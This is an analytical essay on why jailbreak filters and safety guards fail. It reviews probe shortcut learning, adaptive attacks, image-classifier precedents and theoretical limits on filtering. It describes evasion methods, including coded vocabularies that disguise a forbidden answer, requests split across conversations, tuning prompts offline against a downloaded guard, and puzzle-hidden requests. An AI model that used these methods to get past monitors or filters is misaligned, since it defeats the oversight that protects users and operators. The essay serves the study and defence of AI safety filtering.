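Narrow training data are most harmful when they let a model reach the right label for the wrong reason. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *False Sense of Security* with probes, small classifiers that read a target model's internal activations. Using seven open models, they trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless instructions. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on unused prompts from the same collections, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. Nobody had written these prompts to fool a probe, and probes on larger models did no better.

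To find out what the probes had learnt, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless questions correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless questions from two of the collections, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learnt the typical phrasing of the harmful prompts. They also reacted to alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

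A probe trained on two small collections can easily learn such a shortcut, because the collections differ in many ways besides harm. Guards trained on much larger datasets can learn shortcuts too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets widely used to train guards and found a surface feature that almost always came with the "safe" label. Guards trained on these datasets relied on it, even when the content was plainly harmful. Two guards whose training data contained a wider variety of safe answers were much less affected. These two also differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that variety was the cause, but the result is what we would expect if the generalisation view were right.

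### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A model that fails on an unfamiliar attack may lack the knowledge to recognise the harm, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, tried to tell these apart for chat models. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no safety training, standard refusal training on harmful requests paired with short refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of jailbreak that the training data did not include.

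Attack success rates usually come from one answer per prompt, often the answer made up of the most probable token at each step. Wang, Qin and colleagues also drew $N$ answers at random and counted the attack as a failure if at least one of the $N$ was safe. This is called best-of-$N$ sampling. Llama Guard 3 8B served as the judge. An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), gives these attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model with the larger training set:

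| Kind of request | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Templates from the internet | 45.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Cipher role-play | 58% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Request in the past tense | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 32% | 44% |

Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude from the middle column that the model knows enough about safety and that refusal training fails to bring this knowledge out consistently. But best-of-$N$ is a lenient test. If a model gives a safe answer with probability $p$ each time, the attack succeeds with probability $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 5\%$, a single attempt succeeds 95% of the time, yet the best-of-64 rate is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. A rare safe answer could come from knowledge the model seldom uses or from chance, since an answer that misses the point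 may also be safe. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that recognised harm should refuse those requests much less often.

The right-hand column is stronger evidence. Here the training examples included written reasoning that applied a set of guidelines to the request and ended in a refusal. GPT-4o wrote these examples, so the model may have learnt something new from them as well as learning to use what it already knew. Even so, the harmful requests were the same as in refusal training, and the model also improved against jailbreaks that were in neither training set. Other methods can also achieve this. On a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained for safety, two methods that act on the model's internal representations cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 2% and 4%, while reasoning training cut it only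 from 32% to 26%.

To explain why short refusals generalise badly, the paper uses a classic bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models trained on one distribution and used on another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(M) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(M) + d_M(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

The error of model $M$ on new attacks is at most its error on the training data, plus the distance $d_M$ between the training data and the attacks, plus a term $\lambda$ for errors that this sort of model can't avoid. The distance depends on how the model represents the texts internally, so training can change it. A short refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on a superficial feature of the training requests. When the researchers plotted the activations of the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, but the jailbreaks lay among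 the harmless requests. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a large distance is consistent with failure but doesn't prove that the distance caused it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that models have knowledge they don't use. In three open chat models, activations at the end of the user's text reflected mainly whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer, they reflected mainly whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector built on the harmfulness signal matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B across several kinds of jailbreak. Mariaccia and colleagues found a similar gap in models' behaviour. Models often answered prompts that they had classified as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did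 so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time.

These results seem to conflict with the failed probes in *False Sense of Security*, which also use internal activations. Both could be true if the models represent harm, but a classifier trained to separate two datasets learns an easier difference between them when there is one.

Training a guard to give one-word verdicts may generalise as poorly as training a chat model to give short refusals. The guard may have learnt enough in pretraining to recognise a disguised request but still judge it by a shortcut. If so, training it to reason first should help. None of this work tests that idea. Wang, Qin and colleagues attacked only chat models, and used Llama Guard as the judge.

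Best-of-$N$ also does not transfer directly to guards. Suppose a guard gives a message the probability $s$ of being unsafe, and an operator samples its one-word verdict $N$ times and blocks the message if any verdict is "unsafe". The chance of a block is $1-(1-s)^N$, which rises with $s$ but adds no information, so the procedure amounts to lowering the threshold. With 64 samples, a harmless message with a score of 2% would be blocked 73% of the time. To show that a guard has unused knowledge, one would have to make it better at separating harmful from harmless messages without training it on new kinds of attack, for example by letting it reason.

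### What the view predicts

If guards fail because attacks are unlike their training data, they should do worse on held-out attacks that differ only in source, style or language, even when nobody has tailored those attacks to the guard. The probes did worse on such attacks, and researchers have tested guards in the same way by leaving one dataset at a time out of training.

More varied training data should also help, and by more than extra data of the same kind. Results from the refusal-trained 8B model fit this. Increasing the number of plain harmful requests in its training data from 800 to 5,000 reduced the success rate of past-tense attacks from 66% to 50%, but the success rates of the other three jailbreaks rose, with persuasion going from 84% to 92%. However, the larger set also had a higher proportion of harmless requests, which alone can make a model more permissive, as the Qwen Team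 found with its guard.

Finally, unfamiliarity should be measurable, and a guard should tend to miss the messages furthest from its training data. Without this prediction, the view would be hard to refute, because one could call any attack out of distribution on the grounds that the guard missed it. Unfamiliarity therefore has to be measured independently of the guard's mistakes, for example with the perplexity or distance scores that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested in their benchmark. The measure also has to account for persuasion and split requests, which get past guards although they read like ordinary conversation.

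## The view that an adaptive attacker is the problem

Security researchers usually start with the attacker rather than the training data. An attacker whose prompt fails will rewrite it until a version gets through, whereas people who write in Bengali don't choose the language because guards handle it badly. The attacker therefore ends up with prompts that the guard misclassifies, whether or not they look unusual. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a similar definition of an adversarial example: an input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", which need not be special in any other way. If this is the main reason jailbreaks work, better training data will reduce a guard's errors, but attackers will keep finding those that remain.

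### Average loss and worst-case loss

Under distribution shift, the usual measure of a guard is its average loss on the new distribution $Q$. For the attacker's version, let $A(x)$ be the set of rewordings of a harmful request $x$ that would still get the same help from the target model. Harmless users don't search for errors, so for their messages $A(x)$ contains only $x$ itself. The two objectives are

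$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The left-hand formula uses messages as they arrive, while in the right-hand one the attacker replaces each harmful request with the rewording on which the guard does worst.

A low average miss rate is weak evidence that a guard will stop an attacker who can search for the messages it misses. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests with 1,000 rewordings each, and a guard misses 1% of the resulting million messages. If the misses are spread evenly, every request has ten rewordings that get through, and an attacker who can find them always succeeds. If the misses are all rewordings of the same ten requests, the attacker succeeds with only 1% of requests. Llama Guard 3 8B was close to the first case with the persona templates. Its average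 miss rate was low, but every harmful prompt could get past it using the templates.

The worst-case loss is also much harder to measure, because nobody can list every rewording. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack proves a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A test that misses the worst rewording will make the guard look safer than it is.

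### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains from trying again. If each attempt evades the filter with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A filter with 99% recall has $p = 1\%$, and after 100 attempts the attacker has a 63% chance of having evaded it.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
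|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These figures are for the filter alone. To succeed, an attempt also has to get a harmful answer from the target model, and that answer has to get past any output filter, so $p$ for the whole system is usually lower.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Most classifiers return the same result for the same message, so a retry helps only if the attacker changes something. Some requests may also be harder to disguise than others. If half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of requests get through within 100 attempts. When the chance varies between requests, the average success rate is always lower than the formula gives for the average $p$.

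Correlation can also help attackers. If one wrapper works for nearly every request, the person who finds it may need hundreds of attempts, but people who copy it usually need only one. An attacker who learns from each failure also increases $p$ over time. If $p$ starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 43%, compared with 10% if $p$ stays at 1%.

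Operators can limit $k$ by capping queries or closing accounts. If an operator closes an account at its fifth flag, an attacker with a constant 1% chance of evading the filter on each attempt has only a 5% chance of evading it before the ban, and needs about 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. The same rule would also ban honest users. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages will get about ten flags, so an operator needs better evidence than a count of flags before banning anyone.

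Neither measure restricts an attacker who has a copy of the filter. Anyone can download an open guard such as Llama Guard, try prompts on it in private, and send the deployed system only those that pass. The attacker must still test how the target model responds, but the filter blocks few of these prompts, so the defender sees fewer failed attempts. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluations shouldn't artificially limit an attacker's computing power, since making attacks slower to compute doesn't by itself make a defence more robust.

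### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had the same problem earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Many proposed defences worked well against existing attacks but failed against adaptive ones, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them disrupted the signal that standard attack programs follow, so the programs failed to find errors that the classifiers still made. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

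One of the seven defences, PixelDefend, relied on an idea close to the out-of-distribution account of jailbreaks. Its developers argued that adversarial images mostly lie in low-probability regions of the distribution of normal images, so PixelDefend moved each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. They reported 46% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues cut to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also constructed adversarial images that Defense-GAN, a similar defence, could generate with its own model of normal data. Those images would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, but the actual version was less precise, and the best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

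The remaining two defences held up as claimed. Both used adversarial training, which searches for damaging alterations during training and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly, so it targets the worst-case loss directly. The stronger of the two classified 47% of the altered images correctly, while four of the broken defences got between 0% and 9% right on the same kind of images with alterations of the same size. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes adversarial training as a poor performer but one of the few defences to keep any advantage against adaptive attacks.

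Developers then began to run adaptive tests themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers, they got past every one. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The paper concludes that the tests could not support the developers' claims, but not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

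Language filters are harder to defend than image classifiers in one respect and easier in another. Image researchers usually allowed only tiny changes to a given picture. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers accept such a limit, since a spammer can write any email that still carries the advertisement. A jailbreak author has similar freedom, so $A(x)$ is much larger than in the image research. On the other hand, the image researchers assumed full access to the classifier, while someone attacking a commercial chat service usually sees only its replies.

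The results for language models so far look much like those for images. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested HiddenDetect, a detector that uses the target model's internal activations, at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts. It caught almost none of the attacks tuned to evade it. With Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, as the target, 90% of these attacks both evaded the detector and obtained a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues report that their own detector still caught 85% of attacks on the same model when they tuned the attacks to evade it. That is a real improvement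 over HiddenDetect, but they ran the test on their own detector, and most of the 13 image defences had also passed their developers' adaptive tests.

### Why a fixed test set is not a security test

A test set is fixed (or static) if its attacks don't change in response to the system being tested. A careful recent example comes from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open models, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% with the plain prompts to 19% with the rewritten ones. The benchmark tests chat models, not separate guards, but tests of guards often have the same design.

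Each attack in this benchmark is a single message that the attacker can't revise after a refusal. The 19% is therefore an average over prompts that weren't chosen to target a particular model's weaknesses. It doesn't measure a determined person's chance of eventually succeeding, which could be higher.

A model can also score well on a fixed test by recognising it. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten prompts and errors by the automated judges. Another is that the models had learnt to refuse any prompt in the form of a known jailbreak, whatever the request. That would lower the attack success rate on this benchmark but give little protection against an attacker who used another form.

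Maple and colleagues keep the attack prompts private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the score a more trustworthy estimate of how well models handle known techniques. The benchmark still isn't an adaptive test, because every model gets the same prompts.

Supporters of fixed tests can reply that most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably copy a prompt from somewhere. Gilmer and colleagues formalize this reply by noting that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. For attackers who reuse known prompts, $R_Q$ is the right measure, and a filter that scores better on a current collection of those prompts should stop more of these attacks. They also note that companies use malware detectors similarly, against unsophisticated attackers or those with little incentive to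 adapt, while assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them.

Such a ranking may not hold against a more determined attacker. *GuardVal* (2025) ranked chat models with a test that refines its prompts over several rounds, and the order differed from the one on fixed benchmarks. Some of the difference may be because benchmark prompts had leaked into training data. Bassani and Sanchez's results show a similar problem for guards. The Granite Guardian models had a large lead on misspelt prompts, but most of it disappeared when a search targeted each guard individually.

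### How far the two views differ

Mathematically, the two views are close. Let $a$ be a rule that turns each harmful request into one of its available rewordings, and let $Q_a$ be the distribution of messages that results. Under mild technical conditions,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \max_a R_{Q_a}(f),$$

because the best rule for the attacker picks the worst rewording of every request. The attacker's messages are thus a shifted distribution like any other, and the worst-case loss is the average loss under the least favourable shift. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) draws the practical conclusion that performance under a well-specified worst-case attack is a lower bound on performance under every other change within the same set. It gives no guarantee outside that set, and for language nobody knows how to specify the set.

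The attacker's shift differs from other distribution shifts because the attacker's best rule $a$ depends on the guard $f$. When a developer retrains the guard on successful attacks, the guard's errors change, and so does the attacker's best rule. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the defender then has no fixed distribution to learn, so the outcome depends on who moves last and how quickly the other side can respond.

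An attacker can also produce a damaging shift using only familiar inputs. Suppose a guard misses 1% of harmful messages drawn from its training distribution $P$, and an attacker writes messages of that kind and keeps only those that get through. The guard misses every message in this collection, even though each is possible under $P$ and at most 100 times as common in the collection as in $P$. An OOD detector would have no basis for flagging these messages, since each one looks like the training data. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) similarly defines worst-case risk as the expected loss on the worst subgroup of a given size.

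If unfamiliarity is the problem, as the generalisation view holds, a guard should fail on strange inputs even when nobody has aimed them at it, as happened with Bengali. If the attacker is the problem, as the security view holds, the same sort of input should get past the guard much more often when someone has aimed it at the guard. Machine-optimised strings allow a comparison because they look equally strange whether or not they are aimed at the guard. WildGuard caught nearly all the strings that Wang and colleagues aimed only at the target model, whereas most of those that Bassani and Sanchez aimed at the guards themselves got through. The two teams used different searches, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is far too large for strangeness alone to be a likely explanation.

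The views also fit together in the formula for repeated attempts. How well a guard generalises largely determines $p$ for a new kind of prompt, while the attacker's patience, skill and access determine $k$ and how fast $p$ rises. If recall rises from 99% to 99.9%, an attacker who doesn't learn needs 1,000 attempts instead of 100 for the same 63% chance of success. This improvement helps a lot if each attempt risks an account or takes an hour of skilled work, but very little if a program can make the attempts overnight on a private copy of the guard.

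## The view that a filter sees and computes less than the model it protects

Some attacks would get past even a filter with perfect judgement, because the target model has information missing from the text the filter reads, or because working out what the text means takes more computation than the filter can do. More varied training data does not solve either problem. By contrast, a better filter could use the same text to avoid the errors that come from narrow training or that a persistent attacker exploits.

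### A recipe that reads like gardening advice

Suppose a customer of the cooking service starts with a word game. For the rest of the conversation, flour is compost, yeast is seed, dough is the flower bed and the oven is the greenhouse. Twenty messages later the customer asks how to start a bed, and the target model replies:

> Mix the compost with warm water and a spoonful of seed, cover the bed for an hour, then leave it in the greenhouse for forty minutes.

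An output filter that reads only this reply gets what looks like slightly odd gardening advice. With the first message, which contains the key, it could read the reply as a bread recipe. The filter lacks information that the target model has.

Let $h$ be everything the filter receives, and let $q(h)$ be the share of exchanges with that same $h$ that are harmful. The filter can't tell these exchanges apart, so even the best possible filter has an error rate of

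$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(q(h),\,1-q(h)\big)\big].$$

If 999 of every 1,000 conversations with the greenhouse reply are really about gardening, the best filter passes the reply and misses one recipe per 1,000 conversations. If other customers copy the code until half of these conversations are about bread, any filter that reads only the reply will be wrong about half of them. Training can improve the filter's estimate of $q(h)$, but it can't help the filter distinguish exchanges that look identical to it.

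Giving the filter the customer's first message solves the problem in this example. But suppose that message describes a long calculation that produces the code, instead of stating the code. The filter then has the same text as the target model but still has to do the calculation. A target model can work through it over thousands of tokens, whereas a guard like Llama Guard gives its verdict in its first word. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes this computation gap as a difference in how deeply the filter and the model reason about the same input.

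A guard that cannot decode Base64 has a mild form of the same problem. Base64 is public and never changes, so a guard can learn to decode it from labelled examples, but its training set cannot include a code that a customer invents after the guard is trained.

Four other theoretical papers try to prove general limits on what filters can do. They differ in how much they prove and in what they imply about real services.

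### Programs and private codes

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge a text by its meaning rather than by surface patterns such as banned words. It starts with computer code, which an operator may want to block because of what it does when run. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Problems that no algorithm can solve in every case are called undecidable.

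Suppose a program runs a calculation and prints a bread recipe only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always tell whether such a program would print the recipe could also tell whether any calculation ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they point to malware detection as evidence that predicting a program's behaviour is also hard in practice.

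*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out what undecidability implies for filters. If a model can produce any string of text, a filter that makes no errors exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given string breaks the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings. They stress that this result sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate.

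A filter that errs on infinitely many texts can still err extremely rarely. For any service, there is some length that only one answer in a billion exceeds. The number of shorter texts is finite, so in principle a table could list the correct label for each. A filter that used this table would err on at most one answer in a billion. Nobody could build such a table, because the possible texts of just 100 letters outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The practical question, which undecidability doesn't settle, is therefore how much computation a good filter needs.

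Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that is closer to the gardening example and holds for answers of limited length. It has three assumptions:

- The target model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter reads only the answer and does not know which code the user has.
- A coded text counts as forbidden whenever its recipient can decode it into something forbidden.

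Under these assumptions, the operator must forbid either every answer or none. Suppose the operator forbids the plain recipe but allows the greenhouse reply. Some reversible code swaps these two texts, and the customer might have it, so the operator must forbid the greenhouse reply too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other allowed text.

The proof depends mostly on its third assumption, which forbids any text that someone might be able to decode into a recipe, however unlikely that is. Even the answer "yes" would therefore be forbidden. A real operator cares about $q(h)$, and nearly all advice about compost contains no hidden recipe. The theorem shows that a filter reading only answers can never be certain, which is much weaker than showing that it is often wrong.

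Attackers also face a practical difficulty. Someone who doesn't yet have the recipe can't choose a code that turns it into a particular harmless paragraph, so they need a general code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models may apply complicated codes incorrectly, but expect fewer mistakes from a model that can run programs to do the encoding.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Splitting a request needs no code at all. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful text as

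$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n),$$

where the $e_i$ are harmless pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. They call it a mosaic prompt when the user requests each piece in a separate conversation. This works against any rule for judging single texts, including a list of banned words.

In their most extreme case, the operator permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks the target model to write the recipe privately, convert it into binary digits and reveal one digit per conversation. If the text has $B$ binary digits and the operator permits $K$ different answers, the user needs about

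$$\frac{B}{\log_2 K}$$

conversations. A 300-word recipe has roughly 1,800 characters, or 14,400 binary digits at eight per character. With two permitted answers and a limit of 100 conversations a day, extracting it would take 144 days. With 1,000 permitted answers, it would take about two weeks. A normal chat service permits so many different answers that one could carry the entire recipe, so the operator can raise the cost of this attack only by making the service much less useful.

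The attack also requires the model to produce the same recipe every time, and the instructions have to get past any input filter. Realistic splitting takes far fewer conversations, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A model that will output single letters, an example from Glukhov and colleagues, is no help to someone who doesn't already know the order. Splitting is therefore most useful to people who already understand much of the subject. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat misuse as a security problem and also use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

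### Puzzles that the filter has no time to solve

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about the computation gap between an LLM that its operator doesn't trust and the much faster input filter the operator puts in front of it. They argue that the filter has to be faster, since otherwise the operator could use the filter's model instead of the untrusted one.

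The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times. The squarings have to happen one after another, so extra computers barely help. Someone who knows the primes $p$ and $q$ can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, let $n = 5 \times 11 = 55$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The exponent is $2^{10} = 1024$, which leaves a remainder of 24 on division by $4 \times 10 = 40$. The puzzle's creator therefore only needs $2^{24}$, which leaves a remainder of 16 on division by 55. Ten squarings give the same answer. If $t$ is a billion,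 the shortcut is still quick but the squarings are not.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and Ball and colleagues use this to hide a request behind such a puzzle. The attacker runs a simple model that writes innocent prompts, but replaces its random numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request. These look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompt looks ordinary. Ball and colleagues then construct a target model that recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On almost all innocent prompts, this model behaves like the original LLM.

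If $F$ is the filter and $G'$ is the attacker's version of $G$, then for any filter much faster than the target model,

$$\Pr_{z \sim G'}\big[F(z)=\text{flag}\big] - \Pr_{z \sim G}\big[F(z)=\text{flag}\big] \approx 0.$$

This is the filter's recall on the attacks minus its false positive rate. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts catches about 1% of the attacks, so on these prompts it does no better than flagging at random. The theorem also applies to OOD detectors. The hidden requests have almost the same distribution as innocent prompts, so no detector of comparable speed could recognise them as unfamiliar.

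"Much faster" here means that the filter's running time must grow more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon$ below 1, where $t$ is roughly the target model's running time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the target's computation. Two variants of the theorem cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key of its own. Both cases are more like an attack using a model that someone has tampered with than a jailbreak of a normal one.

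Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed model is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract (a program that controls digital money). That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but nobody has shown that a normally trained LLM would decode requests hidden in this way, and an LLM that couldn't decode them would just answer the innocent prompt.

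They also consider a filter that rewords prompts instead of blocking them, which might destroy a hidden request. They show that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's text) can survive a certain kind of edit, an attacker can hide requests that survive it too. They add that watermarks with full guarantees against rewording don't yet exist.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about answers applies even to filters that also read the prompt and have more computing time than the target model. It assumes that only an "oracle", which stands for the real world, can determine how harmful an answer is. They construct a model and an oracle for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Their motivating example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem is less relevant to a bread recipe, because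 a filter can easily recognise a recipe written in plain words, and the customer has to be able to use it. In the main construction, uncovering the harm would take exponentially long, so a customer couldn't do it either.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the broadest claim. He is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the article appeared in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026. NIST quotes him as saying, "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts."

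His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts and that a "checker" accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For a prompt $x$ and a number $n$, the proof uses the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so for each $n$ the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

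Suppose the checker could verify one of these statements for every $n$. Someone could then write a program that searches through all pairs of forbidden prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a pair, then outputs the prompt. The program would stay short as $n$ grows, because only the number $n$ inside it changes. If $n$ is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. A program of about 10,000 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is impossible, so for large $n$ the checker can never verify such a statement, even when it is true.

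The unprovable truth is about how short a program could produce the prompt, while a filter only needs to determine whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose the cooking service forbids every prompt that contains the word "bread". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's proof applies to them, but a simple word search finds every one. Amer and colleagues show that a filter can enforce rules of this kind exactly. The proof therefore doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

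The version of the theorem for prompts of limited length has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false. The checker correctly doesn't accept it, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem.

The service actually wants to stop recipes, and "b4ke br3ad" gets around a ban on the word. Vassilev makes a similar, informal argument that filters apply a finite set of rules, while language can be ambiguous in endless ways. One of his examples is a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use, which could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. This argument is a more convincing reason to expect errors, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

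The proof also gives no error rate. Vassilev says it gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, which leaves room for defenders to make attacks harder. He hopes that constant testing and updating will make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, but the theorem doesn't show whether that is achievable.

### Which replies answer which result

Defenders of filters mainly reply that failures may be rare, that disguising a request may make the model's answer worse, that a filter can read the whole exchange, and that a filter can read the target model's activations. Each reply counters only some of the results.

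| Result | Could failures still be rare? | Does the disguise spoil the answer? | Does reading the whole exchange help? | Does reading activations help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour is undecidable | Yes | No | No | Only if the target model has worked out what the program does |
| A private code hides the answer | Yes, in ordinary traffic | Often | Yes, if the exchange contains a usable key | Probably |
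| Permitted parts form a harmful whole | Yes, in ordinary traffic | Sometimes | Only within one conversation | Not across conversations |
| A puzzle hides the prompt | Yes, if real models don't decode such prompts | No | Yes, if the answer is readable | Yes, in principle |
| An answer hides its harm | Yes, if real models don't write such answers | No | No | The theorem doesn't cover this |
| Some truths about prompts are unprovable | Yes | The proof doesn't involve a disguise | The proof allows for any checker | The proof allows for any checker |

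Neither Vassilev's proof nor the argument from Rice's theorem establishes how often difficult cases occur, so the reply that they may be rare is decisive against both as claims about practice. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, answers a similar argument about superintelligent AI in this way. It points out that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet we hardly call people "unpredictable in principle", because the programs they carry out are not arbitrary. The analogy is weaker for filters, since attackers can deliberately look for difficult cases, as malware authors do. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy state the error rate it tolerates, the expected use and the kind of attacker.

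The reply that failures are rare is weaker against private codes and split requests, because anyone who learns a method that works can use it every time. Ball and colleagues' filter fails on nearly every hidden request, so failures are rare only if the models that companies deploy can't decode such requests.

Loss of answer quality matters most for private codes. If the gardening code uses "dig" for both kneading and folding, the customer can't tell which one to do. A richer code avoids this but is harder for the model to apply, though more capable models will probably make fewer mistakes with it. A program can work just as well when its purpose is hidden. The model that Ball and colleagues construct gives almost the same answers to hidden requests as the original LLM gives to plain ones.

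Glukhov and colleagues concede that their theorem about private codes doesn't apply to a filter that reads the whole exchange. Such a filter can use the customer's first message to decode the greenhouse reply. But it won't always find a usable key, because standard cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret even if a third reads all their messages. The filter could still flag the attempt to set up a code, though this would also interrupt people who are only playing a word game. Reading the answer also helps against Ball and colleagues' hidden prompts. The model they construct replies to the decrypted request as the original LLM would, so a harmful answer appears in plain words and an output filter can catch it.

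Activations are a promising input for a filter because the target model has already done the decoding. To answer in the gardening code, the model probably has to represent bread internally, and a small classifier might detect this without repeating the work. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Glukhov and colleagues cover filters of this kind. But the classifier still has to learn how harm is represented in the activations, and the probes in *False Sense of Security* learnt the phrasing of their training prompts instead. A filter that closes the computation gap this way can therefore still fail to generalise. It also can't detect harm when only the user combines the pieces into something harmful.

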